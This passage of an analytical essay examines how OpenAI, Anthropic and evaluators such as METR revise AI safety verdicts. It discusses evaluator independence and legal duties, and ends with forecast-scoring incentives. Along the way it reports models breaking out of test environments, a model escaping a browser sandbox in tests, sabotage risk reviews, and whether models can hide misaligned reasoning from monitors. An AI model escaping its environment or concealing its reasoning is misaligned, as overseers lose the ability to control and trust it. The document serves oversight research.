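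On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for the next model, Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. By September 1, it was sure that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model built a complete attack on a hardened browser, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, which Sol had been unable to do. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical in August and September, so readers can trace the change of verdict to the evidence.

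Only the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold", which took 25 days, was strictly a revision, because the June verdict concerned a different model. The press did not always distinguish "cannot rule out" from "meets the threshold". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on August 10 that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", three weeks before OpenAI said so.

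The classification led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and to delay parts of the model's development and its release. OpenAI had separately halted some frontier training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, so the classification does not account for the whole slowdown. If duties generally made companies slow to admit that a threshold might have been reached, one would expect a delay here, but OpenAI published within a day.

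The timing of the restrictions may help explain this. OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, so confirming the level later added little to the burden. By September 1, it had restarted the largest of its paused training runs and decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, which followed two days later. It is at least as likely that the expert tests took three weeks as that OpenAI put off confirming the level until doing so was less disruptive. Either way, the wait did little harm because the precautions were already in place.

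A high cybersecurity rating also helps sell the product, because customers who defend networks are paying for the same ability that makes the model dangerous. In November, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra for security specialists. It was rated Critical, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI announced that the new model had turned 948 known Linux vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 166 for Sol. Incidents in which a model's filters were off or it broke into the wrong company do not help sell it.

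### Small corrections and a resignation

Many revisions do not change the safety judgment. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several made within a month of the card's publication on September 3. On September 9, OpenAI explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It also removed a chart it thought was confusing. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

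OpenAI lost very little by making these changes. The September 9 additions still matter, because in them OpenAI tells readers to put less weight on the card's favourable alignment results. Anyone can see this in the dated log. If OpenAI had replaced the file without a log, most readers would never have known that the first version was less cautious.

A month after the card came out, David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He also told Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026) that the company's "culture is broken".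 OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing problems as they appear, and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. Robinson criticizes the way OpenAI works here, but does not identify a verdict that the company knew to be wrong. His criticism does make it more plausible that revision is slow partly because a team that must write the next launch report has little time to reopen the last one. Robinson had already left when he wrote, so he had less to lose than colleagues who stayed, but a departing employee can also have grievances that colour the account.

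### Which revisions came fastest

| Judgment | Original and revised statement | New evidence | Delay | Prompted by | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment risk | "Very low", then "low" | Break-ins during tests | About three months unnoticed, then three weeks | OpenAI's disclosure | Bad publicity; no broad slowdown |
| Anthropic, weapons risk in February | "Very low", then "low" | Filters off for 11 months | About four months after the gap closed | Unclear | Review of 133 million exchanges; bad publicity |
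| Anthropic, cause of the July incidents | Mainly operational, then misaligned behaviour too | Reruns and closer reading of transcripts | One to two months | Its own experiments, with METR and Congress waiting | Admission that it had claimed too much |
| OpenAI, Astra's cyber capability | "Cannot rule out" Critical, then "meets" it | Complete attacks in expert tests | 25 days; the first warning took one day | Its own tests | Paused work and a later release |
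| OpenAI, Astra's health scores | Wrong scores, then corrected ones | A misconfigured test | 19 days after publication | Not stated | Little |

Companies do not consistently revise their safety judgments faster when they find the evidence themselves. OpenAI took a day to issue its warning about Astra, but Anthropic took about four months to make the weapons correction, even though it may have found that gap unaided. Outsiders made their clearest difference earlier in the process, by getting Anthropic to look for break-ins it had missed since April. METR played a similar role when it asked for the transcripts, and when it reviewed the February risk report and expected Anthropic to amend it.

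The effect of duties is no clearer. McNamara and colleagues' lenders avoided the ratings that triggered intervention, but here the verdict with the heaviest duties came fastest, and two verdicts with no obvious duties took three weeks and four months. Astra may have been too far past the threshold to dispute, whereas the lenders were most tempted in borderline cases. Anthropic's acceleration verdict, with figures close to the threshold, is more like those cases, and it took longer.

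How quickly a company reports bad news may depend more on the kind of news than on either of these factors. OpenAI was quickest to report that its model was very capable. Anthropic took longer to say that its safeguards had failed and that its models had behaved worse than it first thought. News that a model is very capable frightens people but also impresses them, while the other two findings only embarrass the company. Five cases from two companies can't establish this pattern, especially because the model in the quickest case was also unreleased and the easiest to postpone.

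### Revisions that leave no document

All these cases ended in a published change. A company that finds evidence against a verdict and does nothing usually leaves no document to include in the table, so published revisions can give a badly misleading picture of how quickly companies revise.

Suppose two companies each receive ten pieces of evidence that call for a revision. The first company publishes four revisions after one month and two after six months, and never publishes the other four. The second publishes four after one month and six after six months. The average time to publish a revision is 2.7 months for the first company and 4 months for the second. The first company's average is lower because it leaves out the four hardest cases, which the company never published.

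The same problem distorts the comparison between discoveries made by a company and those made by outsiders. The public may learn of an outsider's discovery whatever the company does, but it usually learns of the company's own discoveries only if the company chooses to publish them. The internal discoveries that become public are therefore the ones the company was most willing to admit, and their disclosure will tend to look prompt. OpenAI's quick announcement about Astra is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its own discoveries in general.

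An unchanged rating does not prove suppression either. On August 7, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. The Critical level requires far more than one successful attack, so there may have been nothing to revise. Sometimes readers know that evidence exists but cannot judge whether the rating took proper account of it, because the details are withheld. According to the review that Anthropic had Mythos 5 write, the company redacted from the August report an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment.

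These cases also come only from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they cannot show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI revise their judgments more readily. The Next Web remarked that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. If that is right, the rivals may have had no such failures, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. It is unclear who would be responsible for a correction in such a company. Companies that publish more will also have more to correct, so counting corrections can make a more open company look less reliable.

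Measuring how often companies fail to revise a safety judgment requires a list of the occasions when they had reason to. Casar sought part of that list by asking Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether the company had disclosed those events to anyone. By his account, Anthropic's August reply did not address the question. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. This is much more informative than the first search, but it omits the milder cases, which would show how often the company had noticed a warning and decided that its published judgment did not need to change.

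## How outside evaluators revise, and who controls what they publish

Evaluators can publish evidence that a company would leave out, but they also have their own earlier findings to defend. An evaluator that agreed with a "very low" rating in March may learn in August that the rating was wrong, and correcting the company then means admitting its own mistake. The evaluator also gets most of its evidence from the company, which can withdraw access. If the evaluator publishes an unwelcome reversal, it could lose the chance to do the next review.

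METR is the best case to study because it has reviewed several consecutive Anthropic reports and described its process. Donations fund METR, though the companies it assesses have given it access to their models at no charge. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

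METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's permission. In a footnote, METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls. It contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. Dropping weak claims is good practice, but it biases a report if equally weak flattering claims stay in, and METR did not mention dropping any of those.

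### Two reviews of one report

METR's first full review of an Anthropic risk assessment covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the pilot as practice for duties the company might later adopt, and released METR's review with the report on October 28. METR had started work on August 20 and commented on several drafts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's verdict. Its main disagreement was about concealment. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought simple misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual" and never appear in what the model wrote.

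An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's report contained 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version had 3 significant and 9 minor objections, some of them new. The total fell because Anthropic had changed its report in response to many of the original objections. METR gave these counts in a footnote, so readers can tell that its criticism softened, but they cannot read most of the objections it removed.

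In an appendix, METR described one exchange in detail. It had asked Anthropic whether training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to keep bad motives out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. Without METR's appendix, the public would not have known about this revision.

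For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR instead published separate reviews of the original and revised versions. It received the original on February 11, 2026, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic replied on March 3 with the revised report. METR again published two reviews in May, for the original and revised versions of the section on automated research.

METR agreed in both versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's changes led METR to remove two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had considered mainly how reinforcement learning might give a model dangerous goals, although other stages of training could too. The other was that Anthropic had not specified in testable terms what abilities sabotage would require. METR moved from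 "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but remained "uncertain" whether the model could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests.

For the pilot, METR published only counts, but this time it listed the eight removed objections in an appendix to each review. Readers can therefore ask whether Anthropic's new text answers the objections or METR simply gave in. Comparing the two reviews also reveals smaller changes that the appendix does not spell out, such as the move from "mostly agree" to "agree". METR recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

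Even two reviews do not record everything, since METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic gave it private explanations. Readers usually have to trust that those explanations were good. In one case, Anthropic told METR that its own SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

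METR remembered from the pilot that the 2025 verdict had depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report left that condition out. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and kept the objection in both reviews because Anthropic had not done so.

METR was also less sure about concealment in its March report than in its October one. In October it mostly agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning, but in March it was uncertain about a similar claim for Opus 4.6. The models and claims differed, so this was not strictly a revision, but an evaluator trying to look consistent would have found it easier to mostly agree again.

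### Vetoes, redactions and delays

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the Opus 4.6 reviews. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. In the end, METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

Anthropic had the same veto over METR's review of the misalignment section of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed during its checks. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced better terms for METR, but the reviewers had begun under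 the old terms.

A company that can veto publication can distort the public record even if it never edits a report. Suppose an evaluator re-examines 50 of its earlier findings and reverses 10 of them. If the company blocks half of the reversals and none of the confirmations, the public will see 5 reversals in 45 reviews, or 11% instead of 20%. Both the evaluator and its earlier findings will look more reliable than they were.

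Blocking a review is harder if people know that it is under way. Anthropic let METR say throughout that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so people would have asked questions if no review had appeared. The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no power to approve or block it, but each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. Four companies stayed, and readers cannot know whether another took part and left.

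Joint editing leaves even less trace, because readers see only the final wording. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the result. An evaluator can refuse to approve a text it thinks is false, but the two sides can easily soften a sentence such as "we no longer hold our earlier view" into one they both accept.

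The terms Anthropic announced in October are better for an evaluator that needs to contradict its earlier findings. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to that of employees and will publish its own results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the results. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

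Redactions allow an evaluator to say that it changed its mind but may prevent it from explaining why. If the earlier finding rested on public evidence and the new one rests on internal data that the company wants removed, the earlier finding will seem better supported to readers, even if the evaluator has good reason to abandon it. The evaluator may also lose some of the credit that participants in the experiments by John and colleagues gave to changes based on evidence.

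METR protects itself partly by keeping the right to tell readers that a company has redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. For its November study of accelerated research, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need to see the evidence to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a general opinion, nobody can tell whether it investigated competently, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to this standard, although METR kept its prompts and code private. Cotra wrote this in September, six weeks before METR published its heavily redacted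 study of acceleration at Anthropic.

In mid-November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess agreed parts of its work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to postpone publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He also thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

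A delay does not change the new finding, but people keep relying on the old one in the meantime. Suppose an assessor approves a safeguard, later discovers that it no longer works, and agrees to wait 30 days before publishing. If OpenAI spends the month repairing the safeguard, the wait may protect the public, because announcing the flaw would help attackers. If OpenAI instead releases another model that depends on the safeguard, customers will be relying on an approval that the assessor already knows is out of date.

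Delaying publication also makes the assessor look slow, because readers see when it published its revision but not when it changed its mind, unless it gives both dates. An assessor can refuse a request for delay, but one that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree.

### How evaluators have corrected their own figures

Evaluators also publish measurements that do not need a company's approval. If concern for reputation alone made them slow to revise old findings, they should be slow to revise these measurements too.

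METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has revised its time-horizon estimates more than once, and has also changed its view of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has revised a prominent forecast of the supply of training data.

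| Estimate | Old figure | New figure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: doubling time of time horizons since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (January 2026) | A larger set of tasks, with more long ones |
| METR: time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes (January 2026) | The same |
| METR: time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 14.5 hours | About 12 hours (March 2026) | A modelling mistake |
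| METR: effect of AI on experienced programmers | Tasks took 19% longer | 18% less time for returning participants, 4% less for new ones (February 2026) | A new experiment, which METR considered unreliable |
| Epoch AI: when developers will run out of good human-written text for training | Before 2026 | Between 2026 and 2032 (2024) | More text proved usable, and models can train on it several times |

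The January revision was the most important for forecasts of AI risk. METR had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The seemingly small change in doubling time means that time horizons were growing about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

The March correction, by contrast, lowered METR's estimates. METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, and within two weeks it announced that a mistake in its statistical model had inflated the estimates for recent systems. Admitting this may have been fairly easy, because the new figure was well inside METR's original range of 6 to 98 hours. The same error would have seemed larger if METR had published only the 14.5-hour figure.

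The productivity result was harder to give up. In July 2025 METR reported that 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The finding was surprising, and people who doubted the value of AI cited it widely. METR began another experiment in August and reported on it in February 2026. AI seemed to save time in that experiment, although the margins of error for both groups of developers included no effect.

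METR did not trust the new figures either. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the experiment may well have understated the benefit. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but declined to say by how much and began redesigning the experiment.

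METR published the direction of the change, along with its reasons for distrusting the size, rather than leaving its well-known result without an update until it had a better experiment. It did not withdraw the 19% figure, which it measured with the tools of early 2025 and which may still be right for them.

### Are evaluators reluctant to revise?

These corrections show little sign of the reluctance that reputational models predict. METR revised its figures in both directions, made one correction within two weeks and weakened its own most quotable finding. As with company revisions, the sample excludes errors that an evaluator never mentioned. Still, an evaluator trying to protect its past work would have been unlikely to admit these errors.

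Measurements may be a special case because they come with margins of error, other researchers can reanalyse them, and the next model provides a new test. Li's experts have the most reason to be honest when the truth will come out and they trust their later evidence. No company had to agree to METR's corrections, and METR did not risk its access by making them.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment of catastrophic risk in the pilot review, in both reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and in its May and November reviews of accelerated research, but often criticised the argument for it. Anthropic may have been right each time, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill would also find it easier to criticise the company's reasoning than to reject its conclusion. The reviews are consistent with both explanations.

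METR disagreed most sharply with Anthropic in November, when METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in July. By then METR had much deeper access, and Anthropic could no longer veto its work. The facts had also changed, so the better terms don't fully explain the disagreement. METR was also contradicting Anthropic, not revising its own earlier opinion about the same models.

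The Opus 4.6 sabotage reviews are a better test of whether METR would reverse itself. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in the "very low" verdict if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In July, Anthropic found break-ins that had long gone unnoticed, so the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seemed in March, even if Opus 4.6 had no part in the break-ins. METR had promised an updated review if Anthropic changed the public report in ways that affected METR's opinion, but made no such promise about new evidence.

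## Rules and procedures that make early revision pay

Most formal duties to revise AI risk assessments apply when a company releases a model or on a scheduled date. Like METR's promise to update its reviews, they seldom require revision when new evidence contradicts a published conclusion. Several procedures could make prompt revision more attractive, though most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI.

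### Existing duties to revise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. In the European Union, companies that offer general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains similar duties. US securities law imposes other duties on companies that sell shares to the public.

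| Rule | Trigger for a new assessment or correction | Deadline | Who checks | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The calendar; a much more capable or riskier model | Every three to six months; at public release; 30 days for an internal model | Anthropic's leadership, sometimes an outside reviewer | None under the policy itself |
| EU code | Good grounds to think the case for accepting the risk has been seriously weakened; the calendar | A "reasonable" time; usually every six months for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
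| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model; the calendar, for internal use | At release; every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's emergency services office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same | The same | An office in New York's financial regulator; the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
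| US securities law | Discovery that a past statement important to investors was wrong | A reasonable time | The securities regulator, investors and courts | Penalties and investor lawsuits |

Anthropic's policy does not always require an early update when new evidence emerges about an existing model. The 30-day deadline for an internal model starts when the company determines that the model could pose much greater risks, so a company that is unsure can delay the deadline by delaying that decision. Anthropic generally reports changes to its safeguards in the next risk report, which is consistent with its waiting four months to disclose that its weapons filters had been off. Each report must describe such lapses and what they meant for the overall risk. The schedule therefore worked, though slowly, when Anthropic corrected its February weapons verdict. The policy does not similarly require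 Anthropic to revisit earlier verdicts on what models can do.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer who runs its Responsible Scaling Policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees see the full report and can raise concerns. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

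The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to revise their assessments when the evidence changes. A company must update its report on a model if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such reasons include a serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model", and developments that make earlier tests less valid. Because the code covers similar models, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could have obliged other companies to reopen their assessments.

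The code gives a company five business days to send the AI Office a finished update but sets no precise deadline for producing one, requiring only that it take a "reasonable" time. Most of the temptation to delay arises in that earlier period, while the company is deciding what to write. The AI Office receives the report almost unredacted, so it can see evidence that the public cannot, but its resources are limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the size of the evaluation unit in July, just before the office gained its enforcement powers. The office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

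Revising a report can be risky for a company in Europe because the new version may suggest that the old one was careless, but staying silent is risky too. The penalty clause in the European Commission's *Article 101* covers intentional and negligent breaches, as well as misleading answers to the office's requests.

The two American state laws contain no general duty to revise a risk assessment after a model's release. They require a summary of the assessment at release and regular summaries, sent to a state office, of the risks from internal use. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The deadline starts when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't gain time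 by declining to reach a conclusion. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The break-ins involving Anthropic's models probably would not have counted, because nobody was hurt and the models were not deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls.

Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception lets a company correct an honest mistake without admitting a violation. A company that repeats a conclusion after seeing strong evidence against it has a weaker defence. However, leaving an old document online may not count as making a new statement, so a company could be legally safer saying nothing than repeating the conclusion.

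The penalties alone are unlikely to change much. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them.

US courts distinguish between correcting a statement and updating it. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court explained that a company must correct a factual statement if it later learns that the statement was wrong when made. The court rejected a broader duty to update forecasts that were reasonable at first but that later events contradicted, though another appeals court has accepted a narrow version of that duty. A company might therefore have to correct a miscounted survey answer if it mattered to investors,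 but might not have to update a prediction about the pace of AI research.

A company going public has a stronger reason to revise early, because it can fix doubtful passages in its registration document before the document takes effect. Anthropic's three versions in 16 days fit this incentive. Once a company's shares are trading, a correction may prompt a lawsuit by causing the price drop that investors need to prove a loss. But delaying the correction increases the number of buyers who can claim they overpaid.

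### Reviews on fixed dates

If a company's unscheduled revisions usually contain bad news, a new one will alarm readers before they open it. A scheduled report does not have this effect, because it is due whatever the news. It also requires the company to either change its earlier verdict or repeat it, and repeating it is a new statement that the company may have to defend.

The drawback of a fixed schedule is that new evidence has to wait for the next review. If evidence is equally likely to arrive on any day, the average wait with six-monthly reviews is three months. Anthropic's reports can also describe its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier, which raises the average wait to as much as four months. A fixed schedule may even discourage urgent revisions, because readers will assume that any revision published between reports concerns something serious.

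More frequent reviews can lead to rushed work. Anthropic originally set a three-month interval, finished one round of tests three days late, and then lengthened the interval to avoid rushing. Each report also gives its authors another conclusion to defend, which is why Li found that a client is sometimes better off asking for one late report than for two.

A company could reduce both problems by publishing test results as they arrive and verdicts only on fixed dates. New evidence would reach readers quickly without giving the company more verdicts to defend. The EU code similarly lets a company that needs more time send a short interim report, covering its reasons for accepting the risk and any major changes, and complete the rest within 15 business days.

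Nobody has compared AI companies that review on fixed dates with similar companies that don't. Löffler's comparison of credit rating policies with twice-yearly checks indirectly supports fixed dates. But that support is limited because the comparison was a calculation rather than a trial, and because rating agencies assess thousands of borrowers by much the same method.

### Deciding in advance what would change the verdict

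An assessor can write down what evidence would change a verdict before anyone has seen that evidence. A later revision then looks like following a rule instead of admitting an error. Setting the criteria in advance may also limit the biased evaluation that Schultze and colleagues found, because it is hard to dismiss a test as unrealistic after saying it would change your mind.

The EU code requires companies to list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would fail, and to update the report if one occurs. Anthropic's February report had such a list for sabotage. Companies must send the EU lists to the AI Office but don't have to publish them in full. A company that keeps its list private may respond to the regulator, but it gets no credit from the public for following its own rule.

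A good trigger specifies the test, the score, who will run the test and how soon the assessor must respond. An assessor who uses probabilities can also state in advance how each result would change the estimate. In the worked example from the first section, the assessor could publish the 2% estimate with a promise to move to 11% after a positive test and 0.9% after a negative one. The biosecurity experts' conditional estimate of epidemic risk worked much the same way.

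An assessor who chooses a test in advance may choose the wrong one. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they could miss new dangers or be too cautious. A company may also explain away a result that exceeds its threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly exceeded Anthropic's threshold on one set of research tasks, and the company based its verdict on other evidence.

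A trigger could instead require a published review by a set date and leave the assessor free to keep the verdict. Under that rule, Opus 4.6's score would not have decided the verdict, but Anthropic would have had to explain promptly why the score should not change it. Such a rule is weaker than an automatic change of verdict, but it is harder to criticise as mechanical and gives a company less reason to avoid naming a trigger.

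### Giving the second assessment to another team

The EU code calls for companies to separate the people who assess risk from those who build products. A company can do this by giving risk assessment to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the process is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these arrangements reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

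This separation should weaken the commercial motive for a favourable verdict, but it does little to reduce the wish to defend an earlier verdict, because the same risk officer can write the first assessment and every later one. Anthropic's policy has a similar limitation, because the same two executives, including the chief executive, approve successive risk reports.

To deal with self-justification, a company would have to change who makes the judgment. The evidence that this works is mixed. Ratings at the Argentine bank improved before a handover, while Barton and colleagues found that newcomers judged better on average but still often chose badly. The bank's experience suggests announcing the handover in advance, which a company could do by stating in each risk report that a different team will write the next one.

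New teams also lack the earlier team's knowledge. METR noticed that a condition was missing from Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report because it had also reviewed the 2025 report. A second team should therefore receive the whole file, but it could write down its own estimate before reading the earlier verdict. Lukyanov's model supports hiding the first opinion when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. Nobody has tested sharing the file but delaying the verdict in AI assessments.

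### Version histories and rewritten thresholds

A version history stops an author from quietly replacing an old verdict. The EU code requires each updated report to include a dated changelog that explains how and why it changed. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online and marks the changes in most of the recent ones, so readers can check the company's descriptions of its own edits. In April 2026, its website described two changes as minor, "neither of which significantly change the substance" of the policy, but the policy's own changelog said that the new threshold for AI-accelerated research involved some substantive changes.

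A visible record of changes could either discourage or encourage revision. An author who cannot hide a reversal may be less willing to make one, which would be worse for readers than a silent correction. But authors can earn a reputation for revising promptly only if readers can see their revisions. OpenAI's log for the Astra system card is mildly encouraging because the company kept adding public corrections, though none of them was very damaging.

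Most logs record when a document changed, but not when the author learned of the evidence. Including both dates would let readers measure the delay. California and New York already require companies to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of documents published under their laws, so investigators could sometimes reconstruct what a company knew.

Changes to thresholds need a record too, because a company can avoid changing a verdict by changing the threshold. Under both state laws, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's law does not define the term. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, so the law may not require a justification for important changes to the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's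 own rule sets a stricter deadline, requiring the company to publish a new version of that policy no later than the day it takes effect.

The simplest protection would be to apply both the old and new thresholds for a while. The company in the first section's example, which raised its threshold from 60 to 80, could report "met under the old threshold, not met under the new one" in its next two reports. It could still fix a badly chosen threshold, but doing so would no longer hide the change in the evidence.

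### Reporting evidence separately from the duties it triggers

Anthropic addressed the incentive against declaring a threshold met by reducing the duties that follow. For instance, it turned some of its most burdensome safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. This made it easier to declare a threshold met, but the declaration now provides less protection. Williams and Freund doubt that a company's report of unacceptable risk would provoke the same public response as a pause if the company released the model anyway.

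A company could keep strong duties but have someone other than its assessment team decide when they apply. The team would publish test results and a probability, and the board or a regulator would decide what precautions to require in response. The team would no longer announce a burdensome decision itself, although its members would still know what their probability was likely to lead to. McNamara and colleagues' lenders did not separate assessment from decision in this way.

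Duties could also increase gradually with the estimated risk. Suppose a company must spend $100 million on precautions once it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Revising the estimate from 45% to 55% would cost it the full $100 million. If the required spending instead rose by $1 million for each percentage point, the same revision would cost $10 million, which would mostly remove the temptation to stay just below 50%. But an early revision from 2% to 11% would cost $9 million instead of nothing, so gradual duties could discourage small revisions.

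Anthropic suggests in its policy that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding versions of the precautions may be sensible. OpenAI's early controls on Astra worked similarly, but one case cannot show whether those controls made the company more ready to confirm the Critical level.

### Scoring every day of a forecast

Forecasting tournaments can reward prompt revision directly. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. On day 20 of a question that closes on day 100, she sees evidence that justifies 60%. If she believes the probability is p and publishes r, her expected Brier score is

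expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Lower scores are better. The term p(1 − p) reflects uncertainty she cannot avoid, and (r − p)² is the penalty for publishing something other than what she believes. Once she has seen the evidence, publishing 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and staying at 10% gives 0.49. Each day of delay therefore adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 to her expected score for that day. If she waits from day 20 to day 80, the penalty applies on 60 days out of 100, which raises her average score by 0.15.

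| What she does | Expected score if every day counts | Expected score if only the final forecast counts |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to 60% on day 20 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Moves to 35% on day 20 and 60% on day 80 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Stays at 10% until day 80 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

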